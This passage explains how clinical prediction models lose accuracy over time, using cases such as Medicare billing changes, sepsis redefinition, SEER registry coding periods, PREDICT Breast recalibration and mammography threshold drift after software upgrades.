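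The researchers say this happened because Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 or over, stopped paying for inpatient consultations in March 2018. Their best evidence is that consultations fell from 1.3% to 0.4% among members of Medicare plans but stayed at 0.4% among everyone else. The share of patients with heart failure hardly changed, so a change in case mix cannot explain the fall.

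The model's features did not include insurance type, but heart failure had partly substituted for it, because 1.8% of Medicare members had the disease compared with less than 0.1% of other patients. When the rule changed, heart failure became a much weaker predictor of a consultation.

Ji and colleagues defined the outcome by five billing codes. A hospital that could no longer bill for a consultation might have recorded the visit under another code, so patients may still have seen the same specialists. The model's target changed, but the claims do not show whether patients' care also changed.

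The 2018 model had an AUROC of 0.741 on the 2019 patients, compared with 0.760 for a new model. The researchers tried to correct the 2018 model by multiplying its predictions by 0.23 for patients with heart failure and by 0.33 for those with narrowed arteries, roughly the proportions by which consultations had fallen. This lowered its AUROC to 0.712.

They prove that such a correction works under four conditions, one of which is that the outcome's overall frequency stays the same, but here it had fallen by a third. The two diseases also often occur together. Applying both reductions to a patient with both diseases would cut the prediction to 8% of its original value, even though both reductions stem from a single payment change. Removing features whose effect had changed or was uncertain did even worse, with an AUROC of 0.705, because those features still carried useful information.

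In another of their examples, the outcome became more common. Among patients who had recently left a nursing facility, the share receiving nursing care in the next three months rose from 16% in 2015 to 55% in 2016. The researchers suggest that penalties for readmissions may have led hospitals to send sicker patients to nursing facilities, but they had no comparison group to test this.

### When the definition of a disease changes

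A new definition of a disease changes which patients count as having it. For example, the older definition of sepsis required an infection and at least two of four signs, such as fever and a fast heart rate. In 2016, an international task force redefined sepsis as an infection that causes organs to fail.

Suppose that of 1,000 patients with infections, 400 have at least two of the signs, 200 have failing organs, and 120 have both. A model that flags patients with at least two signs would have an AUROC of 1 under the old definition of sepsis, because the definition uses the same rule. Under the new definition, 30% of the patients it flags have sepsis, as do 13% of the others. Its AUROC drops to 0.63, even though the patients are the same.

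Real models use more features, so the loss would usually be smaller. But a new definition selects different patients, so it can harm discrimination as well as calibration, whereas the constant under-recording described earlier hardly affects the ranking of patients.

In the kidney disease case described earlier, the change of formula for kidney function itself had little effect on how well the model ranked patients. The two formulas can give different results for the same blood sample, so the new one can move a patient across the threshold for stage 3 disease. But once Ji and colleagues had merged the codes, the old model ranked patients about as well as a new one.

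How often staff check for a disease can affect its recorded frequency as much as its formal definition does. Van Calster and colleagues cite a review of models for delirium, a state of sudden confusion, in which 27 studies used many different assessment methods. Some assessed patients once a day and others more often, and the frequency of delirium varied widely as a result. If a hospital replaced a daily check with one on every shift, it would probably record more delirium, and a model built before the change would seem to underestimate the risk.

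### When a model's warnings work

A model can also change outcomes itself. Developers usually train it on patients treated before it existed, so once its warnings lead doctors to prevent deaths, its predictions no longer match patients' outcomes. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can observe what would have happened without the intervention.

Suppose a hospital sees 1,000 patients a year, of whom 100 have a 40% risk of dying and 900 have a 5% risk. A model predicts these risks correctly and flags everyone at 25% or above, and flagged patients receive a treatment that halves their risk. After a year, the hospital refits the model to that year's outcomes.

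| | Before the model | Model in use | After the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk of the 100 patients | none | 40% | 20% |
| Flagged and treated | no | yes | no |
| Deaths among these 100 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Deaths among the other 900 | 45 | 45 | 45 |
| Deaths the model predicts | none | 85 | 65 |
| AUROC | none | 0.61 | 0.70 |

In the model's first year, treating the patients it flags prevents 20 deaths. The model predicted 85 deaths and only 65 occurred, so it appears to overpredict. Refitting it on these outcomes lowers the predicted risk of death for high-risk patients to 20%, because treatment reduced their risk. The refitted model no longer flags these patients, so they don't receive the treatment and 40 of them die.

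The AUROC is misleading here. It is lower in the year when using the model saves lives, because successful treatment brings the death rate of high-risk patients closer to that of other patients. After the refit, the AUROC rises again because more of the patients the model ranks highest die.

Another refit would restore the warnings, and the cycle would repeat. Training on all past years would slow the cycle but not stop it. If the first year's data predate the model and the hospital refits it every year on all the data to date, the average risk of the 100 patients falls gradually from 40% to 24%. The warnings first disappear in the sixth year, and again every fourth year after that.

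The opposite problem arises when doctors withhold treatment because a model predicts a poor outcome. Suppose 40% of a group would die with treatment and 60% without it, but a faulty model predicts that 60% will die even with treatment. If doctors therefore withhold treatment, 60% die and the model appears perfectly calibrated.

Using EuroSCORE may also affect its accuracy, because it helps doctors and patients decide whether to operate. Patients who are refused surgery never enter the data on operations, and those who have surgery despite a high score may be fitter than the score suggests. This could partly explain why, as Sinha and colleagues note, EuroSCORE II tends to overestimate risk most in the highest-risk patients.

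Using a model can also change how staff record its features. Van Calster and colleagues warn that predictions can become less accurate when measurements are better than those in the training data. In a study of ovarian tumours they describe, the share of patients recorded as using hormonal therapy ranged from 0% to about 20% between clinicians. Clinicians with higher shares had asked about it more thoroughly. A model that prompted every clinician to ask could therefore receive different answers for similar patients than its training data contained.

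### A heart attack model in daily use

Evidence from hospitals is difficult to interpret because other things change after a model's introduction. Reynard, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, set out a plan for studying a model called T-MACS, which hospitals in Greater Manchester use for patients with chest pain. It estimates the risk of a heart attack from seven features, one of which is the blood level of troponin:

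logit(risk) = −4.766 + 0.089 × troponin + terms for six other findings

A patient with a troponin result of 5 and none of the other findings has a predicted risk of 1.3%. Visible sweating adds 2.058 to the logit, which raises the risk to 9.4%. Patients below 2% count as very low risk, and doctors can send them home after one blood test.

If patients whom T-MACS rates as very low risk go home without further tests, doctors may miss some of their heart attacks, and the model would seem safer than it is. The first hospitals to use T-MACS therefore had to give every patient two troponin tests three hours apart. The researchers also planned to search national records for later heart attacks and deaths.

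Reynard and colleagues expect that using T-MACS to predict heart attacks will change both the mix of patients and the link between the model's features and heart attacks. Their study could detect a loss of calibration, but because doctors had used T-MACS in all of its roughly 14,000 visits, it could not separate the model's effect from the effects of new tests or a changing population. That would require a comparison with similar patients whose doctors did not see the prediction.

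A simple check is to compare patients just above and just below the alert threshold. In the example with a threshold of 25%, a patient with a predicted risk of 26% would be treated and have an actual risk of 13%, while an untreated patient with a predicted risk of 24% would have an actual risk of 24%. A general improvement in care would lower the actual risk of both patients, so a sudden drop at the threshold suggests that the alerts are working. The check needs many patients near the threshold, and it fails if doctors treat patients on both sides alike.

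### Modelling the treatment

One remedy is to include the treatment T as a feature, estimate P(Y|X, T), and base alerts on the risk without treatment. In the example, the model would estimate that high-risk patients die 40% of the time if untreated and 20% if treated, so it would keep flagging them.

This requires reliable records of who received the treatment and when, and some high-risk patients who were not treated. If doctors treat everyone the model flags, the only untreated high-risk patients are in the old records, and the risk for similar patients may have changed since then for other reasons, such as better surgery.

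A more serious problem is that doctors do not choose patients for treatment at random. Suppose half of the 100 flagged patients look very ill and have a 60% risk of dying without treatment, while the other half have a 20% risk, so the average is still 40%. Doctors can see who looks very ill, but the database doesn't record it. They treat only the sicker half, whose risk falls to 30%. The data then show 30% mortality among treated patients and 20% among untreated ones, so the treatment seems harmful. A model trained on these data would estimate each of the 100 patients' risk without treatment at 20%, half the true average.

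The hospital could reduce this bias by recording more of what doctors see, but it can never be certain that it has recorded everything that affects their choice.

### Holding out patients from alerts

The other remedy avoids the bias by withholding alerts for some randomly chosen high-risk patients. They receive usual care, so their outcomes show the risk without the model's influence. The hospital then fits the model to these patients or gives them more weight. It can't simply pool everyone, because with 10% of the high-risk patients held out, the pooled mortality would be 22%, below the alert threshold of 25%.

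If the treatment works, about two of every ten held-out patients would die because nobody saw an alert. Ten patients are also too few to estimate risk precisely. If four of them die, the 95% confidence interval for their risk of death runs from about 12% to 74%. With 100 held-out patients and 40 deaths, the interval narrows to between 30% and 50%, but about 20 of the patients who died would have survived with an alert.

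Such an experiment is easiest to justify before anyone knows whether the alerts help. The hospital could also run the model for a few months without showing clinicians its alerts, then introduce them. This would provide outcomes unaffected by the alerts without withholding an existing service. But these outcomes become outdated as care improves, and once the alerts have proved effective, collecting new outcomes means withholding alerts from patients who would benefit.

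## What do cancer registries and cancer clinics show?

Cancer registries let researchers follow models through decades of change in screening, staging and treatment. The main one in the United States is SEER (Surveillance, Epidemiology, and End Results), a National Cancer Institute programme with data from 1975 onwards. Its registries must record every new cancer among residents of their areas, so the data do not depend on which hospital a patient chose. The nine registries with the longest records cover 9.4% of the US population, and the whole programme now covers about 45.9%, according to *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026).

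SEER records each patient's cause of death along with the usual registry details. *Stage Migration, Treatment Patterns, and Machine Learning-Based Prediction of 12-Month Mortality* (Çınar and Adalı, 2026) lists what SEER leaves out, including smoking, other illnesses, genetic changes in the tumour and all treatment after the first course. A change in any of these missing factors can cause a conditional shift.

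### Why SEER is a hard test

Almost everything in the registry changed over four decades. In later years, tumours were often smaller when doctors found them. For lung cancer, *k-Sample inference via Multimarginal Optimal Transport* (2025) compared four periods between 2004 and 2020 and found more small tumours in the later periods, among both men and women.

Earlier detection also changes the recorded outcome, because registries count survival from the date of diagnosis. Suppose a woman's breast cancer would have caused symptoms in 1996 and killed her in 2000. If a mammogram finds the tumour in 1994, she counts as a five-year survivor even if she still dies in 2000.

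Better scans can raise survival rates in every stage even if no patient lives longer. Suppose 1,000 patients seem to have localised tumours, and 75% of them survive. In 100 of these patients the cancer has spread undetected, and only 30 of those 100 survive. Another 1,000 patients have known spread, and 10% survive. A new scanner moves the 100 patients into the second group. Survival rises from 75% to 80% in the first group and from 10% to 12% in the second, although the same 850 people survive. A model trained before the new scanner would now underestimate survival in both groups.

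SEER registries also changed the fields they used to record the extent of disease, meaning how far a cancer had spread. They used a thirteen-digit code until 1982, a four-digit code from 1983 to 1987, a ten-digit code from 1988 to 2003, and a new set of staging fields from 2004.

### Replaying history year by year

Zhou, Chen and Lipton (2023), in *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time*, used SEER to simulate how a model would have aged if developers had built a new one every year. Their procedure, EMDOT, has five steps for the cancer data:

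1. Choose a year, such as 1990, and treat it as the present.
2. Take the patients diagnosed up to that year and randomly assign 80% to training, 10% to choosing the model's settings and 10% to testing.
3. Train a model and test it on the held-out patients from 1990.
4. Test the same model, unchanged, on everyone diagnosed in 1991, then in 1992, and so on to 2013.
5. Move the present to 1991 and start again.

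EMDOT tests each year's model on every later year, so a model trained on data up to 1990 is five years old when it is tested on patients from 1995. The earlier study of Boston intensive care records by Nestor and colleagues compared three models in each test year.

Zhou and colleagues trained one set of models on all patients to date and another on only the latest four years. Because the full history contains more patients, they also trained models on a random sample of it with as many patients as the four-year window. If the four-year models do worse than the full-history models but as well as the random-sample models, the gap is due to the number of patients. If they do worse than both, the choice of years must matter.

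They ran the procedure on six datasets and compared it with the usual practice of randomly splitting patients from all years. The table gives the AUROC from the random splits for every dataset except the chest X-rays.

| Data | Patients | Outcome | Logistic regression | Gradient boosting | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer, 1975–2013 | 462,023 | 82.0% survived five years | 0.888 | 0.891 | 0.891 |
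| Colon cancer, 1975–2013 | 254,112 | 53.2% survived five years | 0.863 | 0.868 | 0.869 |
| Lung cancer, 1975–2013 | 457,695 | 10.9% survived five years | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.898 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC-IV), 2009–2020 | 53,050 | 6.3% died there | 0.935 | 0.931 | 0.898 |
| Liver transplant candidates, 2005–2017 | 143,709 | 3.2% died within 180 days | 0.846 | 0.854 | 0.847 |
| COVID-19, US hospital patients, 2020–2022 | 941,140 | 20.3% died | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.852 |
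| COVID-19, south-western Pennsylvania, 2020–2022 | 35,293 | 4.3% died within 90 days | 0.928 | 0.930 | 0.928 |

As in the Boston intensive care data, random splits overstated performance. In most years, the AUROC they gave was higher than that of any model a developer could have had by then. Yet random splits were standard. Zhou and colleagues checked the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning in health and found that 21 ignored time when splitting their data and the other two were unclear.

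### Fields that came and went

In lung cancer, the AUROC of newly trained models jumped in 1983, when the four-digit fields were introduced, and again in 1988, when the ten-digit fields replaced them. The new fields contained more information about each tumour. But models trained in the four-digit years later had a large drop in AUROC, and many models trained on the ten-digit fields had a drop around 2003, when the registries stopped using those fields. Model performance also changed suddenly around 1988 and 2003 in breast and colon cancer.

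Among the lung cancer models, performance dropped in 2003 for the four-year models whose training data included only patients diagnosed in 1988 or later, which was the case from 1991 onwards. It did not drop for models trained on the full history, as long as their training data ran past 1988.

Suppose a registry has always recorded whether a cancer has spread in a coarse field, and since 1988 has also recorded it in a more precise one. A model trained on data from 1990 to 1993 can ignore the coarse field, because the precise one contains the same information and more. If it does, it has no information about spread once the precise field disappears. A model trained on data from 1975 to 1993 had to use the coarse field for patients recorded before 1988, so it can still use that field when the precise one is gone.

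The breast cancer data contain such a field, which classes tumours as localised, regional or distant. SEER filled it in throughout the period. This field had the two largest coefficients in the logistic regression that Zhou and colleagues trained on all years. They offer much the same explanation for why training on the full history was robust, but only as a hypothesis, because they did not test it by removing fields one at a time.

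When breast and lung cancer models were 8 to 22 years old, those trained on only four years of data did clearly worse than those trained on the full history. They also did worse than models trained on an equally small random sample of that history, so the benefit of the full history came mainly from the variety of coding periods it covered. For colon cancer, the choice of training data made little difference.

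When the SEER fields changed, the patients' cancers did not, and the registries kept recording tumour size and spread under other names. The item numbers in the Boston intensive care records caused the same problem, and mapping old and new fields to one concept recovered most of the lost performance there. Zhou and colleagues left the SEER fields separate, so their results probably show a larger loss than a careful developer would face. Training on many years of data protects a model from such changes only if some of the old fields remain in use.

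A missing value can be informative about a patient's health. In Çınar and Adalı's lung cancer data, 62.0% of patients without a recorded tumour size died within a year, compared with 30.5% of the others, probably because some were too ill for a full examination. After a field is dropped, however, it is blank for every new patient, so a blank indicates only when the record was made. A model that had learned to associate blanks with higher risk would then overestimate the risk of every new patient.

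### Why logistic regression aged better

In the random splits, the neural network was the best or joint best model for all three cancers, but it led logistic regression by at most 0.006. As the models aged, logistic regression overtook the neural network, after about 30 years for breast cancer, five for colon cancer and four for lung cancer. Gradient boosting also fell behind logistic regression for colon and lung cancer, but stayed ahead of both other models for breast cancer throughout.

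Zhou and colleagues link this to underspecification, where training can produce many models that do equally well on the original data but behave differently on new data. How each model combines its features may also matter. Logistic regression adds up a separate term for each field, so when one field goes blank, the other terms still work as before. A decision tree may split patients on that field first, in which case all patients go down the same branch and any rules in the other branches go unused.

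The result at 30 years rests only on models trained in or before 1983, because later models could not be tested 30 years after training. The neural networks had only three or five hidden units, so the results provide little evidence about much larger models. The results are still a reason to be wary of choosing a model for a lead of a few thousandths.

### Recent data or all the data?

The models for intensive care patients, liver transplant candidates and chest X-rays kept a fairly stable AUROC over time. For the intensive care patients and transplant candidates, training on the latest four years of data worked about as well as training on the full history, or slightly better, while the model was new. Once the model was a year old or more, training on the full history worked better. The larger number of patients explained this advantage, because a sample of the full history with only as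 many patients as the four-year window did no better than the window.

This stability is compatible with the break that Fernández-Narro and colleagues found in MIMIC-IV when hospitals changed their diagnosis codes, because Zhou and colleagues used laboratory results, vital signs and nurses' observations as features, and no diagnosis codes. They also excluded data from before the change of record system in 2008. Their result therefore doesn't cover the database's two best-known breaks, and the approximate dates could have smoothed over smaller ones.

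The national COVID-19 data gave the opposite result. Models trained on the latest four months did better than models trained on all earlier months. The dataset had almost a million patients and few features, so adding more patients did not help. Models trained on only a sample of the history did as well as models trained on all of it.

Models trained around June 2021 later lost the most AUROC. Zhou and colleagues point to changes in the patients' ages and home states at that time. The features also didn't include vaccination, so part of the shift was probably conditional, meaning that risk changed among patients with the same recorded features.

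The Pennsylvania data covered the same pandemic, but there models trained on the full history did better than those trained on four-month windows, because the windows held too little data. With 1,516 deaths in two years, an average window contained only about 250, and models trained on equally small samples of the full history did just as badly. A pandemic therefore does not by itself make old records useless, and a smaller hospital may still need records that a national agency would do better to discard.

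### Five-year outcomes take five years

Zhou and colleagues' cancer simulation has a flaw they do not mention. It trains each model on patients diagnosed up to the simulated present, but nobody would yet know whether those patients would survive five years. At the end of 2003, a developer would have had complete outcomes only for patients diagnosed up to 1998. The latest four-year training window would therefore have been 1995 to 1998, but the simulation uses 2000 to 2003.

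This label lag affects the results for young models most. A model whose training data end in 1998 could not be built until the end of 2003, when EMDOT already counts it as five years old. No hospital could have used a model aged zero to four years, so the results follow a realistic order of events only from age five onward.

In colon and lung cancer, gradient boosting and the neural network both beat logistic regression only during the first four years. If developers had needed to wait for patients' outcomes, as they do in practice, this advantage would have ended before anyone could use the models. Developers could not have benefited from the jump in 1983 either, because the outcomes of the first patients with four-digit fields became complete in 1988, when the registries had just replaced those fields. The ten-digit fields lasted longer, so a developer could have trained a model on them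 from the end of 1993 and used it for another ten years.

The lag is shorter for other outcomes, such as deaths in intensive care, which are known within days or weeks. In the Pennsylvania data, however, 90-day deaths would still have been incomplete for the last three months of every four-month window.

It is also unclear what the cancer models predicted. Zhou and colleagues define the outcome as being confirmed alive five years after the year of diagnosis. But for each cancer, the number of survivors equals the number of patients listed as "alive or dead of other cause". Someone who died of a heart attack after two years may therefore count as a survivor, unless the researchers excluded such patients. If the label came from the registry's final cause of death, a woman who died of breast cancer after 15 years would count as a non-survivor. The outcome would then have changed over time, as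 the fields did, because early patients had decades in which to die of their cancer, while those diagnosed in 2013 had only about five years.

### Using part of a patient's follow-up

Survival models can use incomplete patient histories, so developers do not have to wait for every patient to complete five or ten years of follow-up. Half of the lung cancer patients in Zhou and colleagues' data had a recorded survival of seven months or less, so most of the deaths were known early.

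Period analysis, an established method in cancer statistics, estimates long-term survival from recent years alone. Suppose a developer wants the five-year survival for 2005. The first-year survival rate comes from patients diagnosed in 2005, the second-year rate comes from patients diagnosed in 2004 who survived their first year, and so on. If the five rates are 85%, 90%, 93%, 95% and 96%, their product is 65%. The developer does not have to follow patients for five years after 2005, and deaths from the 1990s do not lower the estimate.

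Booth, Riley and colleagues (2020), in *Temporal recalibration for improving prognostic model development and risk predictions*, tested this idea on colon cancer patients in SEER. They trained models on 48,861 patients from 1996 to 2005 and predicted the ten-year survival of 5,601 patients diagnosed in 2006. A standard model, which treated all years equally, overestimated the ten-year risk of death from colon cancer by 17%.

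A model based only on follow-up from 2004 and 2005 overestimated it by 10%, but used only 2,900 of the 12,040 deaths, which roughly doubled the uncertainty in its coefficients. Booth and colleagues therefore proposed temporal recalibration. This method estimates the effects of age, stage and other features from all the years, then uses the recent follow-up to re-estimate only the baseline hazard, the underlying rate of death to which those effects apply. Temporal recalibration reduced the overestimate to 9%.

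The remaining error is unsurprising, because survival could keep improving during the ten years after the model was built. The three models ranked patients equally well, with a c-index (the counterpart of the AUROC for survival times) of 0.788. EMDOT measured only the AUROC and AUPRC, so it could not have detected the problem that Booth and colleagues were trying to solve.

The wait for outcomes also limits ordinary recalibration. *Using temporal recalibration to improve the calibration of risk prediction models* extends that method to patients who may die of other causes first. It notes that the newest patients may have only three years of follow-up, so their ten-year outcomes are not yet known and cannot be used to correct predictions of ten-year risk.

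### Breast cancer in England since 2000

PREDICT Breast is an online tool that doctors use to estimate a patient's risk of dying of early breast cancer and how much she would benefit from further treatment. Its first two versions were based on data from women diagnosed in eastern England between 1999 and 2003. *An updated PREDICT breast cancer prognostic model* (Grootes, Wishart and Pharoah, 2024) compared the existing version, 2.2, with a new one, 3.0, on English registry data from 2000 to 2017.

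The table covers two groups of regions held out of training, with separate rows for tumours with and without the oestrogen receptor (ER), which determines whether hormone therapy can work. Deaths are those from breast cancer within five years.

| Patients | Observed deaths | Predicted by v2.2 | Predicted by v3.0 | AUROC, v2.2 | AUROC, v3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands, ER-negative | 672 | 871 | 642 | 0.726 | 0.735 |
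| West Midlands, ER-positive | 900 | 1,164 | 858 | 0.826 | 0.831 |
| Other regions, ER-negative | 1,643 | 2,377 | 1,560 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Other regions, ER-positive | 2,228 | 3,527 | 2,262 | 0.857 | 0.861 |

The old version overpredicted deaths by 29% to 58%, yet it ranked the women almost as well as the new one. The overprediction was largest in the other regions, where early records were often incomplete. This excluded many women diagnosed before 2010, so those who remained were probably diagnosed later on average. The pattern is consistent with the model becoming less accurate as survival improved.

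Grootes and colleagues estimated the trend by adding the year of diagnosis as a feature. Among otherwise similar women with ER-positive tumours, the rate of death from breast cancer was about 5% lower for each later year of diagnosis, or 38% lower over ten years. Because the model already included age, tumour size, grade, affected lymph nodes and treatment, this is strong evidence of a conditional shift, although its cause remains uncertain. Grootes and colleagues suggest better-organised care, improved radiotherapy and newer drugs such as trastuzumab as possible causes. More thorough examination of lymph nodes could also have contributed, in the same way as the better scanner in the earlier example.

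Version 2.2 classified 10,053 women in the West Midlands as moderate or high risk, which would make them candidates for chemotherapy. Version 3.0 classified 3,821 of them (38%) as low risk.

If a model uses the year of diagnosis as a feature, its developers must decide how to handle years after the training data end. For a woman diagnosed in 2026, they can either assume that the trend up to 2017 continued or keep the year fixed, in which case the predicted risks may again become too high. *PREDICT v3.0 outperforms v2.2 in young (25–40 years) breast cancer patients* found that both versions overestimated deaths among young Swedish women, v3.0 less than v2.2. That result combines the effects of time, country and age.

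Average accuracy can also hide errors for particular groups. *Transfer Learning and Machine Learning for Training Five Year Survival Prognostic Models* (2025) describes a test of version 3.0 on more than 860,000 SEER patients diagnosed between 2000 and 2018. The tool predicted too few deaths among non-Hispanic Black patients with ER-positive tumours and too many among non-Hispanic Asian patients with ER-negative ones.

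### Lung cancer before and after the pandemic

A registry model can stay accurate without updates over a short period if the registry's fields remain stable. Çınar and Adalı trained models on 87,281 patients diagnosed with lung adenocarcinoma between 2018 and 2021, then used them to predict death within a year for 22,012 patients diagnosed in 2022. They excluded patients diagnosed in 2023 to avoid incomplete outcomes.

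The four models had AUROCs between 0.829 and 0.833 in cross-validation and between 0.834 and 0.840 in 2022. The best model, gradient boosting, had an AUROC only 0.005 higher than that of logistic regression. Its calibration intercept was −0.018 and its slope was 1.031, both close to ideal. It predicted that 34.5% of patients would die, and 34.2% did.

The share of patients who waited more than 90 days for treatment rose from 8.3% in 2018 and 2019 to 11.7% in 2022 and 2023, while the share diagnosed at the most advanced stage fell from 45.7% to 42.8%. The models included each patient's stage as an input, so they could adjust to the change in stage. They did not include waiting time, but the longer waits evidently had little effect on the average risk of death within a year.

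A one-year test is much easier than EMDOT's, which spans decades, and all the patients' stages came from the same coding scheme. A smaller label lag also remains, because outcomes for patients diagnosed in late 2021 became complete only in late 2022. No hospital could therefore have used this exact model for most of the test patients.

Çınar and Adalı also show that a registry field can contain information that would not be available when a prediction is made. Adding five fields recorded after diagnosis, including surgery and chemotherapy, raised gradient boosting's AUROC from 0.840 to 0.880. One of the five was the reason for not operating. Its possible values included death before the operation, and all 116 training patients with that value died within the year.

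This casts some doubt on the colon cancer results in EMDOT. Zhou and colleagues included the same kind of field, and in their logistic regression for all years, the largest coefficient was for having had surgery. A model used at diagnosis would not have this information. The field was complete for every patient from 1975 to 2013, which may also explain why the choice of training years mattered so little in colon cancer.

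### Emergency visits after cancer treatment

Cancer clinics can study shorter-term outcomes than registries can, and they have more detail about each patient. *Diagnostic framework to validate clinical machine learning models locally* (Schuessler, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) used the electronic health records of more than 24,000 patients who began drug treatment for cancer between 2010 and 2022. Its models predicted whether a patient would visit an emergency department or be admitted to hospital within 180 days.

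Schuessler and colleagues' framework has four stages. The first trains and tests models on different years, and the second examines how the patients' features and outcomes have changed. The third compares larger training sets with more recent ones and measures how long a model remains useful. The fourth removes weak features and finds poor data, using feature importance and data valuation, a family of methods that estimate how much each training record helps or harms a model. They applied the framework to a random forest, gradient boosting and LASSO, a form of regression that drops features with little predictive value.

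The study found "moderate signs of drift", with fluctuations in the features, the outcomes and the estimated value of the records. These fluctuations do not establish a conditional shift. New cancer drugs could have changed how often patients needed emergency care, but so could new rules about whom to admit.

Choosing between recent and older data is harder in a clinic than in a national registry. The clinic's cohort averages fewer than 2,000 patients a year, so a four-year window would contain about 7,400. That is closer in size to the Pennsylvania COVID-19 data, where models needed the full history, than to the national data, where they did better without it. However, the clinic learns outcomes sooner. By the end of 2021, it would have known the outcomes of everyone who had started treatment by early July.

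## How do medical imaging models age?

An imaging model's inputs are pixels, whose values depend on the equipment as well as the patient. The X-ray dose, the detector and the software that turns the raw signal into a picture all affect how a tumour looks. If a hospital changes one of them, the same patient with the same disease produces a different image. Researchers call this acquisition shift.

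Changes in imaging settings and software are common. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covers 498 machines, most of those in the UK breast screening programme. Doses, processing settings and software versions varied between machines, and the versions also changed over time. The audit did not measure the effect on AI models. *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare* describes a mammogram archive in which a single software version accounts for 46% of the studies, and notes that versions may track the date because manufacturers update them systematically. Randomly splitting such an archive into training and test sets therefore does not test how a model performs on the next version.

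Imaging papers usually class acquisition shift as covariate shift, but, as with a new coding system, the term doesn't fit exactly. If new software brightens all tissue, a bright patch that used to suggest a tumour may now be normal, so both the images and the risk for a given image have changed.

An archive can also change while the machines stay the same. Doctors may send different patients for scans, or the disease may become more or less common. The labels can change too, because in many archives they come from radiologists' reports. If radiologists start writing "opacity" where they used to write "pneumonia", software that searches the reports will find fewer cases of pneumonia in the same images.

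### Disease causes the image

A model that reads scans infers a disease from its effect on the image, so a natural first assumption is label shift, in which the prevalence of a disease changes but its appearance on a scan does not. Pneumonia is more common in a bad winter than in a mild one, but it makes part of the lung look white on an X-ray in both.

The assumption is less natural for forecasts, as in the earlier example of deaths in an ageing population. Some imaging models also make forecasts, such as predicting from a normal mammogram whether a woman will develop cancer within five years.

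*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski et al., 2023) tells users to check that the disease causes the image before they correct for prevalence. Even then, P(X|Y), the distribution of images for a given disease status, stays the same only if the hospital uses the same equipment and the range of disease severity doesn't change. The hospital must also keep sending the same kinds of patients for imaging, which is easy to overlook.

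Suppose a hospital X-rays 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia, 360 have heart failure and 540 have neither. A model flags 80% of the pneumonia patients, 30% of the heart failure patients, whose lungs can look similar, and 5% of the rest, so its false alarm rate among patients without pneumonia is 15%. The hospital then starts using ultrasound instead of X-rays for 300 of the heart failure patients. Pneumonia prevalence among X-rayed patients rises from 10% to 14.3% (100 of 700), but the share the model flags falls from 21.5% to 17.9%. Prevalence estimated from the flagged share, calculated with the old 15% false alarm rate, would be only 4.4%.

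How staff choose imaging machines for patients can also mislead a model. Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis*, warn that a pneumonia model may rely on marks from the imaging device that are unrelated to pneumonia. If staff use portable machines mainly for patients too ill to leave their beds, a model can learn to associate those machines with disease. It would then overestimate risk if the hospital started using portable machines for healthier patients.

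### Chest X-rays from 2010 to 2018

The longest record of an ageing imaging model comes from MIMIC-CXR, a public archive of X-rays from the same Boston hospital as the MIMIC intensive care data. Zhou and colleagues applied their year-by-year procedure to 376,204 of these X-rays, taken from 2010 to 2018. They trained DenseNet-121, a standard neural network for images, to predict 14 labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. The labels included pneumonia, fractures, fluid around the lungs and "no finding".

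The AUROC was 0.860 when data from all years were split randomly. It stayed "relatively stable" when the researchers trained on earlier years and tested on later ones. As with the intensive care patients, older models did better if their training data covered the full history, apparently because this gave them more images. Label lag was not a problem because a radiologist's report arrives within days.

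This is reasonable evidence that a chest X-ray model at one hospital can keep ranking patients well for several years, but weaker evidence that its performance stayed steady throughout. Zhou and colleagues again knew each date only to within three years, which may have smoothed the results. If a model lost accuracy for six months after a software update, the drop would probably not be visible.

Their measure was also an average of 14 AUROCs, weighted toward common labels. If a label made up 2% of the positive findings and its AUROC fell by 0.20, the average would fall by only 0.004. The later test years could also include new X-rays of patients whose earlier X-rays were in the training data, which could make an old model look better than it would on new patients. The researchers kept each patient's images together when they split the data from the years a model was trained on, but they tested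 the model on all patients from later years.

A model's predicted risks and alarm rates can change even when its AUROC is stable. Suppose a mammography model's scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 for women without cancer and on 2 for women with it, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.64 flags 5% of the women without cancer and 64% of those with it, and the AUROC is 0.92. A software upgrade then raises every score by 0.5. The AUROC stays the same, but the old threshold now flags 13% of the women without cancer and 80% of those with it.

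### Mammography models after an upgrade

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, ran a commercial breast screening model on mammograms from 55,916 women. The model's recall rate, the share of women called back for more tests, roughly tripled after a software upgrade to the mammography machines. The researchers had to set a separate threshold for each software version. With those thresholds, the model would have recalled 91% of the women whose cancers screening had found.

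The same paper also reports a gap in recall rates that arose from moving the model to a new setting, unlike the tripling, which happened over time within one setting. At the threshold chosen in advance, the model would have recalled 48.3% of women, compared with 5.0% in the actual service. Adjusting the threshold to local data reduced the model's recall rate to 13.0%.

Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography model across a longer gap. They set its threshold with data from 2016, then ran it at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024, without using it in any woman's care. After about two weeks, they found that it was flagging far more women than expected, so they raised the threshold. The table gives the recall rates.

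| | Human first reader | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Service 1, original threshold | 3.8% | 11.3% |
| Service 1, adjusted threshold | 4.7% | 6.7% |
| Service 2, original threshold | 5.3% | 12.3% |
| Service 2, adjusted threshold | 4.7% | 10.0% |

The researchers wanted the model to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. The adjustment achieved this at the first service but not at the second. They had to base the adjustment on the recall rate because the women's outcomes were not yet known, and the rate varied considerably from week to week.

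The AUROC was 0.98 in both periods, so a hospital that monitored only discrimination would have seen no problem. The later figure is uncertain because that period included only 73 cancers. Doctors also investigated only women whom human readers had recalled, so a cancer that only the model flagged would count as a false alarm.

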